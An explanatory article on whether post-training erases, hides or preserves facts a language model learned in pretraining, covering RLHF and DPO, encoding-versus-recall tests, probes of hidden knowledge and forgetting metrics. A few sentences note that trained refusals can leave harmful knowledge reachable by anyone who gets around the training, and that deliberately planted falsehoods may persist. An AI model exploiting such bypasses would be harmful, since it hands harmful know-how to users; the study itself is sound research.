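# Does post-training erase or preserve what a language model learned in pretraining?

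## Pretraining, post-training and what could happen to a fact

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is to follow. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict trillions of tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers train the same network further, on much less material, until it behaves like an assistant. Most of what a chatbot can state about the world comes from pretraining. Researchers can test whether post-training leaves that content intact, hides it or destroys it, though mostly on open models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets).

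*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and a post-trained version of it respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, the post-trained version, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Post-training changed the form of the answer and preserved the fact, though the name of a US president is about as easy a test as one could pick.

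### How a model learns a fact

When a network is pretrained on the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", it assigns a probability to every token that could follow the first five words. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. If "Canberra" had a probability of 2%, the penalty is about 3.9; at 90% it is about 0.1. The training algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The association between Australia and Canberra is stored in weights that also serve many other predictions, not in a separate entry for Australia. The algorithm applies the same procedure to false sentences.

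To track how a model learns facts step by step, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, at sizes of 1 and 7 billion parameters and added passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. In the repeated conditions, each passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each exposure immediately raised the probability the model gave to the invented fact, and the gain then partly faded before the next exposure. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, so after 2,000 steps the two had reached a similar level. Learning a fact therefore depends on repeating it often enough to offset forgetting, which begins long before post-training.

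In an experiment with invented facts, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over about the first 300 exposures to a fact and levelled off near 1,000. *LMEnt* (2025), which followed a 1-billion-parameter model through pretraining, reports that the model recalled frequently mentioned facts better, but that frequency alone could not explain all the differences in recall. A base model may therefore answer questions about two facts correctly but have learned one much more firmly than the other before post-training begins.

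### What post-training changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model is still trained to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the text now consists of example answers for it to reproduce. When the examples are instructions paired with good replies, SFT is usually called instruction tuning.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on answers that the model itself produces. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. After an SFT stage, hired labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. From these rankings the team trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. The difference between two scores gives the log odds that a labeler would prefer one answer to the other.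 The language model then wrote answers to new prompts, and an update rule made high-scoring answers more likely. In simplified notation, the quantity to maximise for an answer y is

reward(y) − β · log( p_new(y) / p_start(y) )

where p_start is the probability of the answer under the SFT model and p_new its probability now. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model (its average is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another), and β sets its strength. Without it the model can wander into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate.

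*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to this problem: p_new(y) is proportional to p_start(y) · exp(reward(y)/β). Suppose the starting model answers "Sydney" and "Canberra" equally often when someone asks for Australia's capital, the reward model scores "Canberra" one point higher, and β is 0.5. The odds become e² to 1 in favor of "Canberra", about 7.4 to 1, and "Sydney" falls from 50% to about 12%. In theory, then, RLHF reweights answers the model could already give. But the formula only describes the probabilities of answers, and many different changes to the weights could produce them.

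Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model. It needs pairs of answers to a prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to increase

β · log( p_new(preferred) / p_start(preferred) ) − β · log( p_new(rejected) / p_start(rejected) )

Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues motivate this training with a case close to the Sydney one: a model should retain information about a misconception that half of people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers. They want training to change the model's answers without removing the content it has learned.

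Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and assign the reward. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a training sequence that has become common. The model was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, then went through some intermediate stages, followed by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

### How much text goes into each phase

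Few developers publish these figures, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives them for two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. Instruct answers directly, and Think writes out its reasoning first.

| Stage | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Olmo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Further base training (selected data, long documents) | 150 billion tokens | 150 billion tokens |
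| SFT | 3.4 billion tokens | 45.4 billion tokens |
| DPO | 260,000 answer pairs | 150,000 answer pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | about 172,000 prompts | about 105,000 prompts |

The pretraining text is roughly 1,700 times the size of the Instruct SFT data and 130 times the size of the Think SFT data. The ratio for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, falls between these, with 8 trillion pretraining tokens against 37.5 billion for all of post-training, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026). InstructGPT used far less post-training data than these models, with about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

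I would not conclude from the small amount of text used in post-training that it cannot do much damage, and the figures on computing do not support that conclusion.

Ettinger and colleagues spent about nine of the 56 days they needed for the 32-billion-parameter Think model on post-training, partly because they ran each stage several times with different settings. That share may grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits scaling laws to both phases, and in its extrapolation the best share of computing for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget. Even training on a little text can be disruptive if the weight updates push in one direction for long enough.

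### Two expectations that could not both be right

Researchers had reason to expect a model to lose much of its pretrained knowledge during post-training. *CapTrack* (2026) traces the idea of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a second task can lose the first, to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. This happens because both tasks share the same weights, and nothing in the second task's data penalises new errors on the first. The classic remedies address this by mixing in old examples, penalising changes to the weights, or setting part of the network aside.

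Chatbot developers have trained models in successive stages. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, call this an implicit bet that each stage adds abilities without sacrificing broad world knowledge. Developers had some evidence of the risk. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on several public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation during RLHF. They called this an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing pretraining text into the RLHF updates. But a lower test score does not show what happened to any particular fact.

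### Four fates of one fact

Suppose a base model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The model has encoded the fact, meaning that it can reproduce the fact in at least one context close to the text it learned from. It can also recall the fact, meaning that it can give it in answer to an ordinary question. Post-training could then have any of four outcomes.

In **retention**, the model encodes and recalls the fact as before. When a user asks for the capital of Australia, it still answers "Canberra", though its wording may be more polite than the base model's.

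**Loss of access.** When asked for Australia's capital, the model now answers "Sydney", although nobody trained it to. Yet it still writes "Canberra" in the right place when it continues an encyclopedia-style passage about the Australian parliament. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports a similar case, in which fine-tuning a pretrained model on new facts made its recall of old ones collapse. Removing a single direction from each weight update, the one along which the update was largest, restored that recall, while removing a random direction of the same size did not. Subtracting part of an update cannot teach a model anything about the old facts, so their content must have survived in the weights.

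**Suppression.** The fact is still encoded, but developers have trained the model not to express it. It would be odd to do this for a capital city, but models are routinely trained to refuse requests for instructions on making a poison. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study by Lee and colleagues of a model that DPO had made less toxic. The model still had the components that promote toxic text but had learned to bypass them.

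**Erasure** means that the information is no longer in the weights. No passage about Australia's parliament gets the model to produce "Canberra", and teaching it the fact again takes as much training as teaching it an invented capital would. One cause is limited capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) points out that a small model pretrained on a very large dataset may be able to store new information only by overwriting the old.

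A user who asks one question and does not get "Canberra" cannot tell the last three cases apart. A model might say "Sydney" because it lost access to the fact, lost the fact itself, or was trained to give a false answer. "I don't know" could be a trained evasion or an accurate report from a model that retains nothing of the fact. Harmon and colleagues give the same warning about their own measurements, since a model that starts getting an item wrong may still have knowledge that the test failed to elicit. Without the base model's answer for comparison, the user also cannot rule out that the model never learned the fact.

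Loss of access and suppression are especially hard to tell apart because a model may behave the same way in both cases. They differ partly in their cause, since loss of access is a side effect of training and suppression is what the training rewarded. The categories also lack sharp boundaries. Chang and colleagues measured probabilities that rise and fade by degrees, so a fact may fade only partly.

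Whether post-training erases a fact or only makes it harder to reach affects how the model can be corrected. A better prompt or a little further training may bring back a fact that has become hard to reach, but an erased fact has to come from new training data or from a document the model can consult. If post-training preserves what the model learned in pretraining, it may also preserve falsehoods, including any that someone planted on purpose. Even after a model stops repeating a false claim, the claim may still affect its other answers. The distinction also matters for safety, because anyone who finds a way around the training can still get suppressed knowledge of how to do harm, but not knowledge that has been erased.

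### Looking past the answer

Since answers are ambiguous, researchers also look at what happens inside the network. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how a model splits a prompt into tokens and passes them through several dozen layers. At each layer, the model computes a hidden state for every token, which is a list of numbers that can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The model generates its answer from the last token's hidden state after the final layer. Olmo 3 7B has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

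A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states. Du and colleagues built one to separate true statements from false ones, using statements of the form "The city of X is in Y". They took the mean hidden state over the true statements and subtracted the mean over the false ones, which gave them a direction in the space of hidden states. The further a new statement's hidden state lies along that direction, the more strongly the probe classifies the statement as true. If the probe also correctly classifies statements about cities it wasn't trained on, it has probably picked up something the model computes about truth rather than just a list of examples.

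Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use in its answers. Laubrock tested open models on true and false statements, some containing a negation. Probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use that distinction in their answers. Someone who read only those answers would have concluded that the information was missing. It would also be a mistake to conclude from a successful probe that the model uses the information when it answers, since the probe shows only that a simple rule can read the information out of the hidden states.

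## Storing a fact, recalling it and saying it

A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the fact or because it has stored the fact but fails to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, developed a test that distinguishes these cases using only the model's answers, so they could run it on commercial models whose weights and training data are secret.

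They begin with a text that the model has very probably seen in pretraining. One of their examples is the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. From it they build two kinds of task:

- **Tasks with the original context.** In the completion task, the model gets the article up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue. In the contextual question, it gets the same passage followed by a question about the bassist's name.
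- **Questions without the context.** A direct question asks for whatever comes later in the article (Paterson), and a reverse question asks for what comes first (the band). Each has a formal and a conversational phrasing, which makes four questions.

The completion task alone would be an unfair test of post-trained models, because they are trained to answer questions and may continue an article in some other plausible way. The contextual question gives them another opportunity to produce the fact.

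The model responds eight times to each task, and a second model grades every response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or other. The grade of a task q is

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model *encodes* a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with context. It *knows* the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four questions without context. Calderon and colleagues deliberately made the standard for knowing stricter. One success in a helpful context is decent evidence that the fact is in the weights, but knowledge should not depend on how someone phrases the question or which way round they ask it.

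Suppose a model produces these results for Love and Money:

| Task | Correct responses | g |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| Direct question, formal | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Direct question, conversational | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Reverse question, formal | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Reverse question, conversational | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |

The completion result is enough to count the fact as encoded. The model fails the reverse questions, so it does not know the fact in Calderon and colleagues' sense. But a user who asked for the bassist would usually get the right name, so "knowing" a fact in this sense requires more than answering one ordinary question correctly.

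The formula also leaves out refusals. A model that names Paterson twice and replies "I don't know" six times gets a perfect grade of 1. If a model never gives a gradable answer to either phrasing, Calderon and colleagues drop the fact from their statistics. They dropped 1–4% of facts for nearly all models. The test therefore measures how often a model is right when it answers, and would mostly fail to detect that a model had been trained to withhold answers.

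### Five profiles

Calderon and colleagues asked each model the questions without context twice, once with "thinking" (text the model writes before its final answer) and once without. Some models are specially trained to do this, and others do it when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers always ran the encoding tasks without thinking, to give the model less chance to work out the answer from other facts. They used the results to sort facts into five profiles, shown here with their shares for three of the models.

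| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

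The Love and Money fact above would be a recall failure, unless thinking lifted both reverse questions over the threshold.

The figures come from WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts that Calderon and colleagues built from Wikipedia. They tested 13 models and graded over 4 million responses. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without thinking, failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. In models specially trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but did not directly know, and at most 20% of the facts they did not encode.

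A fact counts as known only if the model answers all four questions about it correctly, so a model that "failed to recall" a fact may still have answered some of them correctly. In the larger models, 40–50% of the failures involved only the reverse questions. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 83% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%.

Popularity affected recall more than encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63% of the obscure ones and 85% of the popular ones. A model that gets an obscure fact wrong has therefore often still encoded it.

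That conclusion is less certain for the small open models that provide most of the evidence on post-training. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, so a wrong answer from the 27-billion-parameter model could easily have either cause.

There are three possible explanations for why thinking helps with questions that need no reasoning. It might make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is right by luck. The model might deduce the answer from other facts, or it might write things about the subject that serve the same purpose as the missing Wikipedia context. Calderon and colleagues favor the last explanation because, in the GPT-5 and Gemini models, thinking made correct answers more consistent, which luck would not do, and helped mainly with facts the models had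 encoded. With thinking, the Gemma models, which had no special training for it, became more likely to get at least one of the eight answers right but less consistent. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that thinking helps models recall facts they otherwise can't, but that when a model invents facts along the way, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

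The encoding test can err in both directions. A model that hasn't stored a fact might pass by guessing the answer from the passage of about 100 words, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess. A model might also fail because neither task brings out a fact it has stored. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence of erasure, and researchers who want to show erasure also measure how quickly the model relearns the fact.

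### Recognizing an answer

People often recognize a name they could not have produced, and language models show a similar difference. WikiProfile includes a four-option multiple-choice version of each question, without context. In this format, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. Random guessing does not explain this, since it would get more than half of eight responses right less than 3% of the time. A model could still have ruled out some wrong options without knowing the right one.

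In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tracked how well models recall and recognize new facts during training. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. At every stage they tested whether each model could produce the fact (recall), and whether it could confirm the fact and reject a false version (recognition). All the models learned to recognize the facts before they could produce them. When they then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

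In another test, Davidson and colleagues replaced the original answers with new ones and trained the models again. The models now produced the new answer but confirmed both the new and old answers as correct. None of the new sentences stated that the old answer was wrong.

Commercial models show the same difference on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right final score about half the time. When Davidson and colleagues proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. These percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces the correct score. Still, the abilities to recognize a fact and to produce it appear and fade at different times, so a multiple-choice test can suggest that a post-trained model has kept a fact when it can no longer produce it.

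### Hidden knowledge

A model's hidden states may distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than anything in its output does. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) call this difference hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. To measure it, they collect many plausible answers to each question, label them as correct or incorrect, and rank them by some score. The model's knowledge K, under that score, is the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher.

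External scores use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model labels the answer correct when prompted to check it. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it processes the question and the answer.

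One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. For Gemma 2 9B, they had two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones ("BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis"), which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. K is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. By generation probability, "BMW" came first at 0.761, "Volvo" second at 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" last. "Volvo" ranked above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K was 3/8. K rose to 5/8 when the model checked each answer, and to 1 with the probe, which ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

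Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe's K was higher than the best external K for every model and type of question. The average relative increase was 40% overall, 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

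For about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. So even a very large number of sampled answers cannot show that a model has lost a fact.

Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest also raised accuracy slightly, from 21.2% for the models' ordinary answers to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

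### What the model knows and what the probe has learned

A probe is a trained classifier, so its success may partly reflect its own training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a check that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They gave words random labels and trained the same kind of probe to predict them. If a probe can learn random labels almost as well as real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence of what the language model learned.

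Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this in other ways. They kept the probe linear and removed overlaps between its training facts and the test facts, so it could not memorize the answers. They also trained it on questions that the model answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one that the model had produced at a high sampling temperature. Otherwise the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer to a question, rather than which answer was right.

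It is harder to rule out that the output already contained the information a probe finds. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model always said yes. When valid conclusions were paired with invalid ones, a probe scored the valid one higher in 96% of pairs. The model's preference for "yes" over "no", measured just before it chose a word, was stronger for the valid one in 89% of pairs. Subtracting a constant from that preference raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe ranked pairs correctly less than one percentage point more often than the output did.

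This particular bias cannot explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the answers, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the order. The more general worry still applies, because Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as hidden only if the internal score beats every possible external score, and they tested three. None of the three was trained, whereas the probe was trained on 2,000 labeled questions. The 40% gap might shrink with a better way of reading the output or grow with a better probe.

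Another check is to test a probe on facts that cannot have been in the model's training text. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, used OLMo 2, whose training text is public, so they could look up which facts it had been trained on. A linear probe on the 7-billion-parameter version scored 80–83% on questions drawn from the training text and 61–64% on questions about events after the model's release. A probe that had only learned what right answers look like should have scored about the same on both. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Ye and colleagues had removed every question about later events that any of their models could answer.

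For rare facts in the training text, they report that a probe reached 84% while the models' answers reached only 54%. The two figures measure different things, so the 30-point gap is not the share of facts that the models store but don't state. The figures are still consistent with the WikiProfile result that models often store obscure facts but cannot use them.

### Finding out what post-training changed

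None of these results shows that post-training caused the gap between storing a fact and recalling it. WikiProfile and *Inside-Out* tested finished models, which may have had the same trouble before post-training. Pretraining alone could account for much of it, since obscure facts appear rarely in the training text and many facts appear in only one order. Villuri and colleagues tested two base models. The smaller one already answered yes to almost everything, so post-training did not create the bias in that model. The other, the base version of a 4-billion-parameter model, did not show the bias.

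Post-training can also improve recall. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning on checkable answers can teach a model to make better use of facts it has already stored.

To measure the effect of post-training, researchers would have to run the encoding tasks and the questions on both a base model and the post-trained model made from it, using the same facts and prompts that suit both models. A base model may respond to a bare question with more questions, so its prompt should include a few worked examples. If the base model both encoded and recalled a fact, the post-trained model's results can be read in three ways. If it passes both tests, it has retained the fact. If it passes only the encoding test, it has lost access to the fact or suppresses it. If it fails both, it may have lost the fact itself.

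The researchers should also count the facts that move from not recalled to recalled, and test the base model twice, because some facts will change category by chance. For example, a model that answers a question correctly 55% of the time will get more than half of eight responses right in only about 48% of runs.

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, come close to this design. They asked base models and their instruction-tuned versions for the areas of 100 places, using unfinished sentences such as "The area of X is". The base version of Gemma 3 27B was right 88% of the time and the tuned version 58%. Switching the tuned version to its usual chat format made almost no difference (59%). The loss was much smaller in two other models (8 points for Gemma 2 27B and 5 for Mistral Nemo), and with only 100 questions, differences that small could be partly chance.

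Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 model forgot facts it had learned, mainly because the share of questions with at least one correct answer among 8 to 12 samples fell from 95% to 69%. This drop shows a loss of recall, but it doesn't show that the facts are no longer stored in the weights. In *Inside-Out*, models sometimes failed to produce the correct answer in 1,000 attempts even though a probe could identify it perfectly. Khalil and Mourad would also need to give the tuned model the passages in which the facts originally appeared and test whether it could complete them.

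## Retention: test results before and after post-training

Khalil and Mourad found the drop in Gemma 3 27B's recall using questions about the areas of places. To test retention more broadly, developers usually run a model on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) before and after post-training and compare the average scores. But the average can stay the same even if the model now gets many questions wrong that it used to get right, as long as it gets about as many others right for the first time.

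*InstructReplay* (2026), a study of how to teach models new facts, measures forgetting as the average fall in score over five benchmarks. If a model starts to fail 50 questions that it used to answer correctly, but gets 50 others in the same benchmark right for the first time, its score on that benchmark stays the same and the 50 losses don't count as forgetting.

Counting individual facts can reveal losses that an average score hides. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on the identifier codes of terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the right code for 43 terms, but during training it began to give wrong codes for 24 of them. It was 90% less likely to start getting a term wrong if that term was in the training data. In an average over all the terms, newly learned codes would have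 offset these losses.

### Counting the answers that change

Harmon and colleagues therefore compare a model's answers question by question. A model can get a question right both times, wrong both times, right and then wrong, or wrong and then right. For a test of N questions they define

F = (questions right before and wrong after) / N

BT = (questions wrong before and right after) / N

F is the forgetting rate and BT the backward transfer.

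On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a model's accuracy might fall from 80% to 70% because 14 answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right. F would then be 14% and BT would be 4%. F minus BT always equals the fall in accuracy, here 10 points, and an average can show only this net change. The same fall could come from 10 losses and no gains, or from 30 losses and 20 gains.

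### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some of these changes have nothing to do with knowledge. A model that guesses may be lucky before post-training and unlucky afterwards, which looks exactly like forgetting. To estimate how often this happens, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. Wrong answers are then (k − 1)/k of all guesses, so the model makes one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong answers:

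lucky guesses = (1 − accuracy) / (k − 1)

In the example, 20% of the answers were wrong before post-training, so about 6.7% were lucky. Afterwards 30% were wrong and 10% lucky. The expected share of answers that go from right to wrong by chance is the share of lucky answers before, multiplied by the share of wrong answers after:

F_chance = (0.20 / 3) × 0.30 = 2%

For changes in the other direction, it is the share of wrong answers before multiplied by the share of lucky answers after:

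BT_chance = 0.20 × (0.30 / 3) = 2%

Subtracting these gives a corrected forgetting rate of 12% and a corrected backward transfer of 2%. (Negative corrected values count as zero.) The two corrections are always equal, so the 10-point difference remains.

A model also can't forget what it never knew. The ceiling on forgetting is the accuracy before post-training minus the lucky guesses, which simplifies to

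F_max = (k × accuracy before − 1) / (k − 1)

In this example, the ceiling on forgetting is 73.3%. The model has lost 12 of those points, or about 16% of what it had learned. The ceiling on backward transfer is 60%, from the same formula applied to the accuracy after post-training.

The correction is probably too small. Suppose a model knows the answers to the same 60% of questions before and after post-training and guesses among four options on the other 40%, so its accuracy is 70% both times. Each guessed question has a 1/4 × 3/4 chance of being right before and wrong after, so about 7.5% of all questions would change from right to wrong by chance. The formula subtracts only 3 percentage points, leaving 4.5 points of apparent forgetting even though the model has forgotten nothing. This error arises because the formula uses the error rate over all questions, but a model that guessed on a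 question before post-training will often have to guess on it again.

Real models seem to guess less randomly than this. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, apparently changed very little in its last round of training, and it had a corrected forgetting rate of 1.3% and a backward transfer of 1.4%. Noise of that size would have little effect on most of the results below, though weaker models guess more and their results may be noisier. Harmon and colleagues also tried a stricter measure, which counted only questions that a model got right in both of two runs or wrong in both, and found the same overall trends.

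### Results at each stage of training

Harmon and colleagues applied these measures to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 benchmarks (the appendix lists 18) that cover close to 100 subjects. The models had 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave base models a few worked examples before each question, and told post-trained models to reason step by step and end with the letter of their answer. The table gives corrected rates for nine of the models. Each row compares a model with the one it was made from, and the last two columns show categories with unusually large losses or gains.

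| Training | Resulting model | Forgetting | Backward transfer | Forgetting in culture | Backward transfer in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% | 17.8% | 4.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 8.2% | 11.0% | 16.5% | 19.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% | 25.3% | 19.3% |
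| Reasoning, from a base model | R1 Distill Llama 8B | 9.3% | 15.4% | 29.0% | 35.0% |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4% | 10.3% | 15.7% | 22.5% |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7% | 9.1% | 12.1% | 11.5% |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4% | 9.7% | 16.4% | 14.7% |
| Reasoning about code, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% | 21.8% | 10.4% |

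Continued pretraining trains a model further on text from one field, before any instruction tuning. It brought few gains on general questions. The mathematics model lost the most in the liberal arts (a category that includes history, law and geography), with a forgetting rate of 20%.

In instruction tuning, losses and gains were closer to equal. Llama 3.1 8B lost 10.8% and gained 11.4%, so its average hardly moved even though more than a fifth of its answers changed. Measured against the ceilings, it lost about 20% of what its base model knew, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14% and the 32-billion-parameter one lost 9%. These models kept most of the knowledge the tests could detect. Many earlier studies of sequential fine-tuning suggested much worse retention, and Harmon and colleagues attribute the difference to how far those studies' experimental setups were from the way developers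 post-train models.

Training a base model to reason produced similar losses and larger gains. When the starting point was already instruction-tuned, the amount and variety of data mattered. The s1.1 and LIMO models, which trained on small datasets, had forgetting rates between 2.6% and 7.7%. With large datasets the range was much wider, from 1.3% for INTELLECT-2 to 28.8% for OpenMath2, a mathematics model. (OpenMath2 belongs to this group in the study, but its ceilings are those of the Llama 3.1 base model, so the comparison apparently starts there.)

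Training on a mixture of subjects was generally associated with less forgetting than training on mathematics or code alone. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting between SFT and reinforcement learning, but their models also differed in data and starting point, so the comparison was not controlled.

The size of the change in a model's weights was a poor predictor of how much it forgot. In Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, the change was 87% as large as the original weights (by the usual measure of vector length), and the forgetting rate was 7.6%. In the first OpenThinker model, also a 7B model, the change was only 1.8%, but the forgetting rate was 12.6%. One started from a base model and the other from an instruction-tuned model, which limits the comparison. Still, the contrast is evidence against assuming that a model has kept its knowledge because its weights changed little.

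### Where the losses and gains fall

The largest losses after instruction tuning were in the categories that Harmon and colleagues call culture and knowledge. Qwen2.5 7B lost 15.0% in knowledge, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 20.6%. Both category names are broader than the tests they cover. Culture consists of two tasks, judging whether statements about sports are plausible and recommending films. Knowledge combines two sections of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with an object-counting task and a reading test based on short stories.

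Most of the factual questions are in other categories, where the losses were smaller. In the liberal arts, the four general Qwen2.5 models lost between 5.3% and 8.7% after instruction tuning, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.6%. In science and technology, the losses were 4.4% to 6.5%. Losses were large on two narrow tasks but modest across a broad range of school and university subjects, so the results don't show that post-training does particular damage to a model's knowledge of culture.

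Gains were largest in mathematics and logic. R1 Distill Llama gained 35.0% in multiple-choice mathematics and 28.9% in logic, and QwQ gained 54.8% on competition problems without answer options. Probably not all of this was new knowledge. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the gain to better use of what the base model had already learned. Their prompts probably contributed too, because on MMLU the base models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, whereas the post-trained models could work through the problem first.

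### Does a larger model forget less?

For instruction tuning, overall forgetting fell as model size increased. Between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters, it fell from 8.5% to 6.7% in the general Qwen2.5 models and from 13.0% to 8.4% in the Coder models.

Harmon and colleagues report the same trend for continued pretraining on code, but the total losses there do not rise or fall steadily with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, they are 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4%. The trend appears only when each loss is divided by the model's ceiling. The smallest model lost 13% of the answers it had previously gotten right, and the largest lost 9%. Larger models get more answers right to begin with, so the same number of lost answers is a smaller share of their total.

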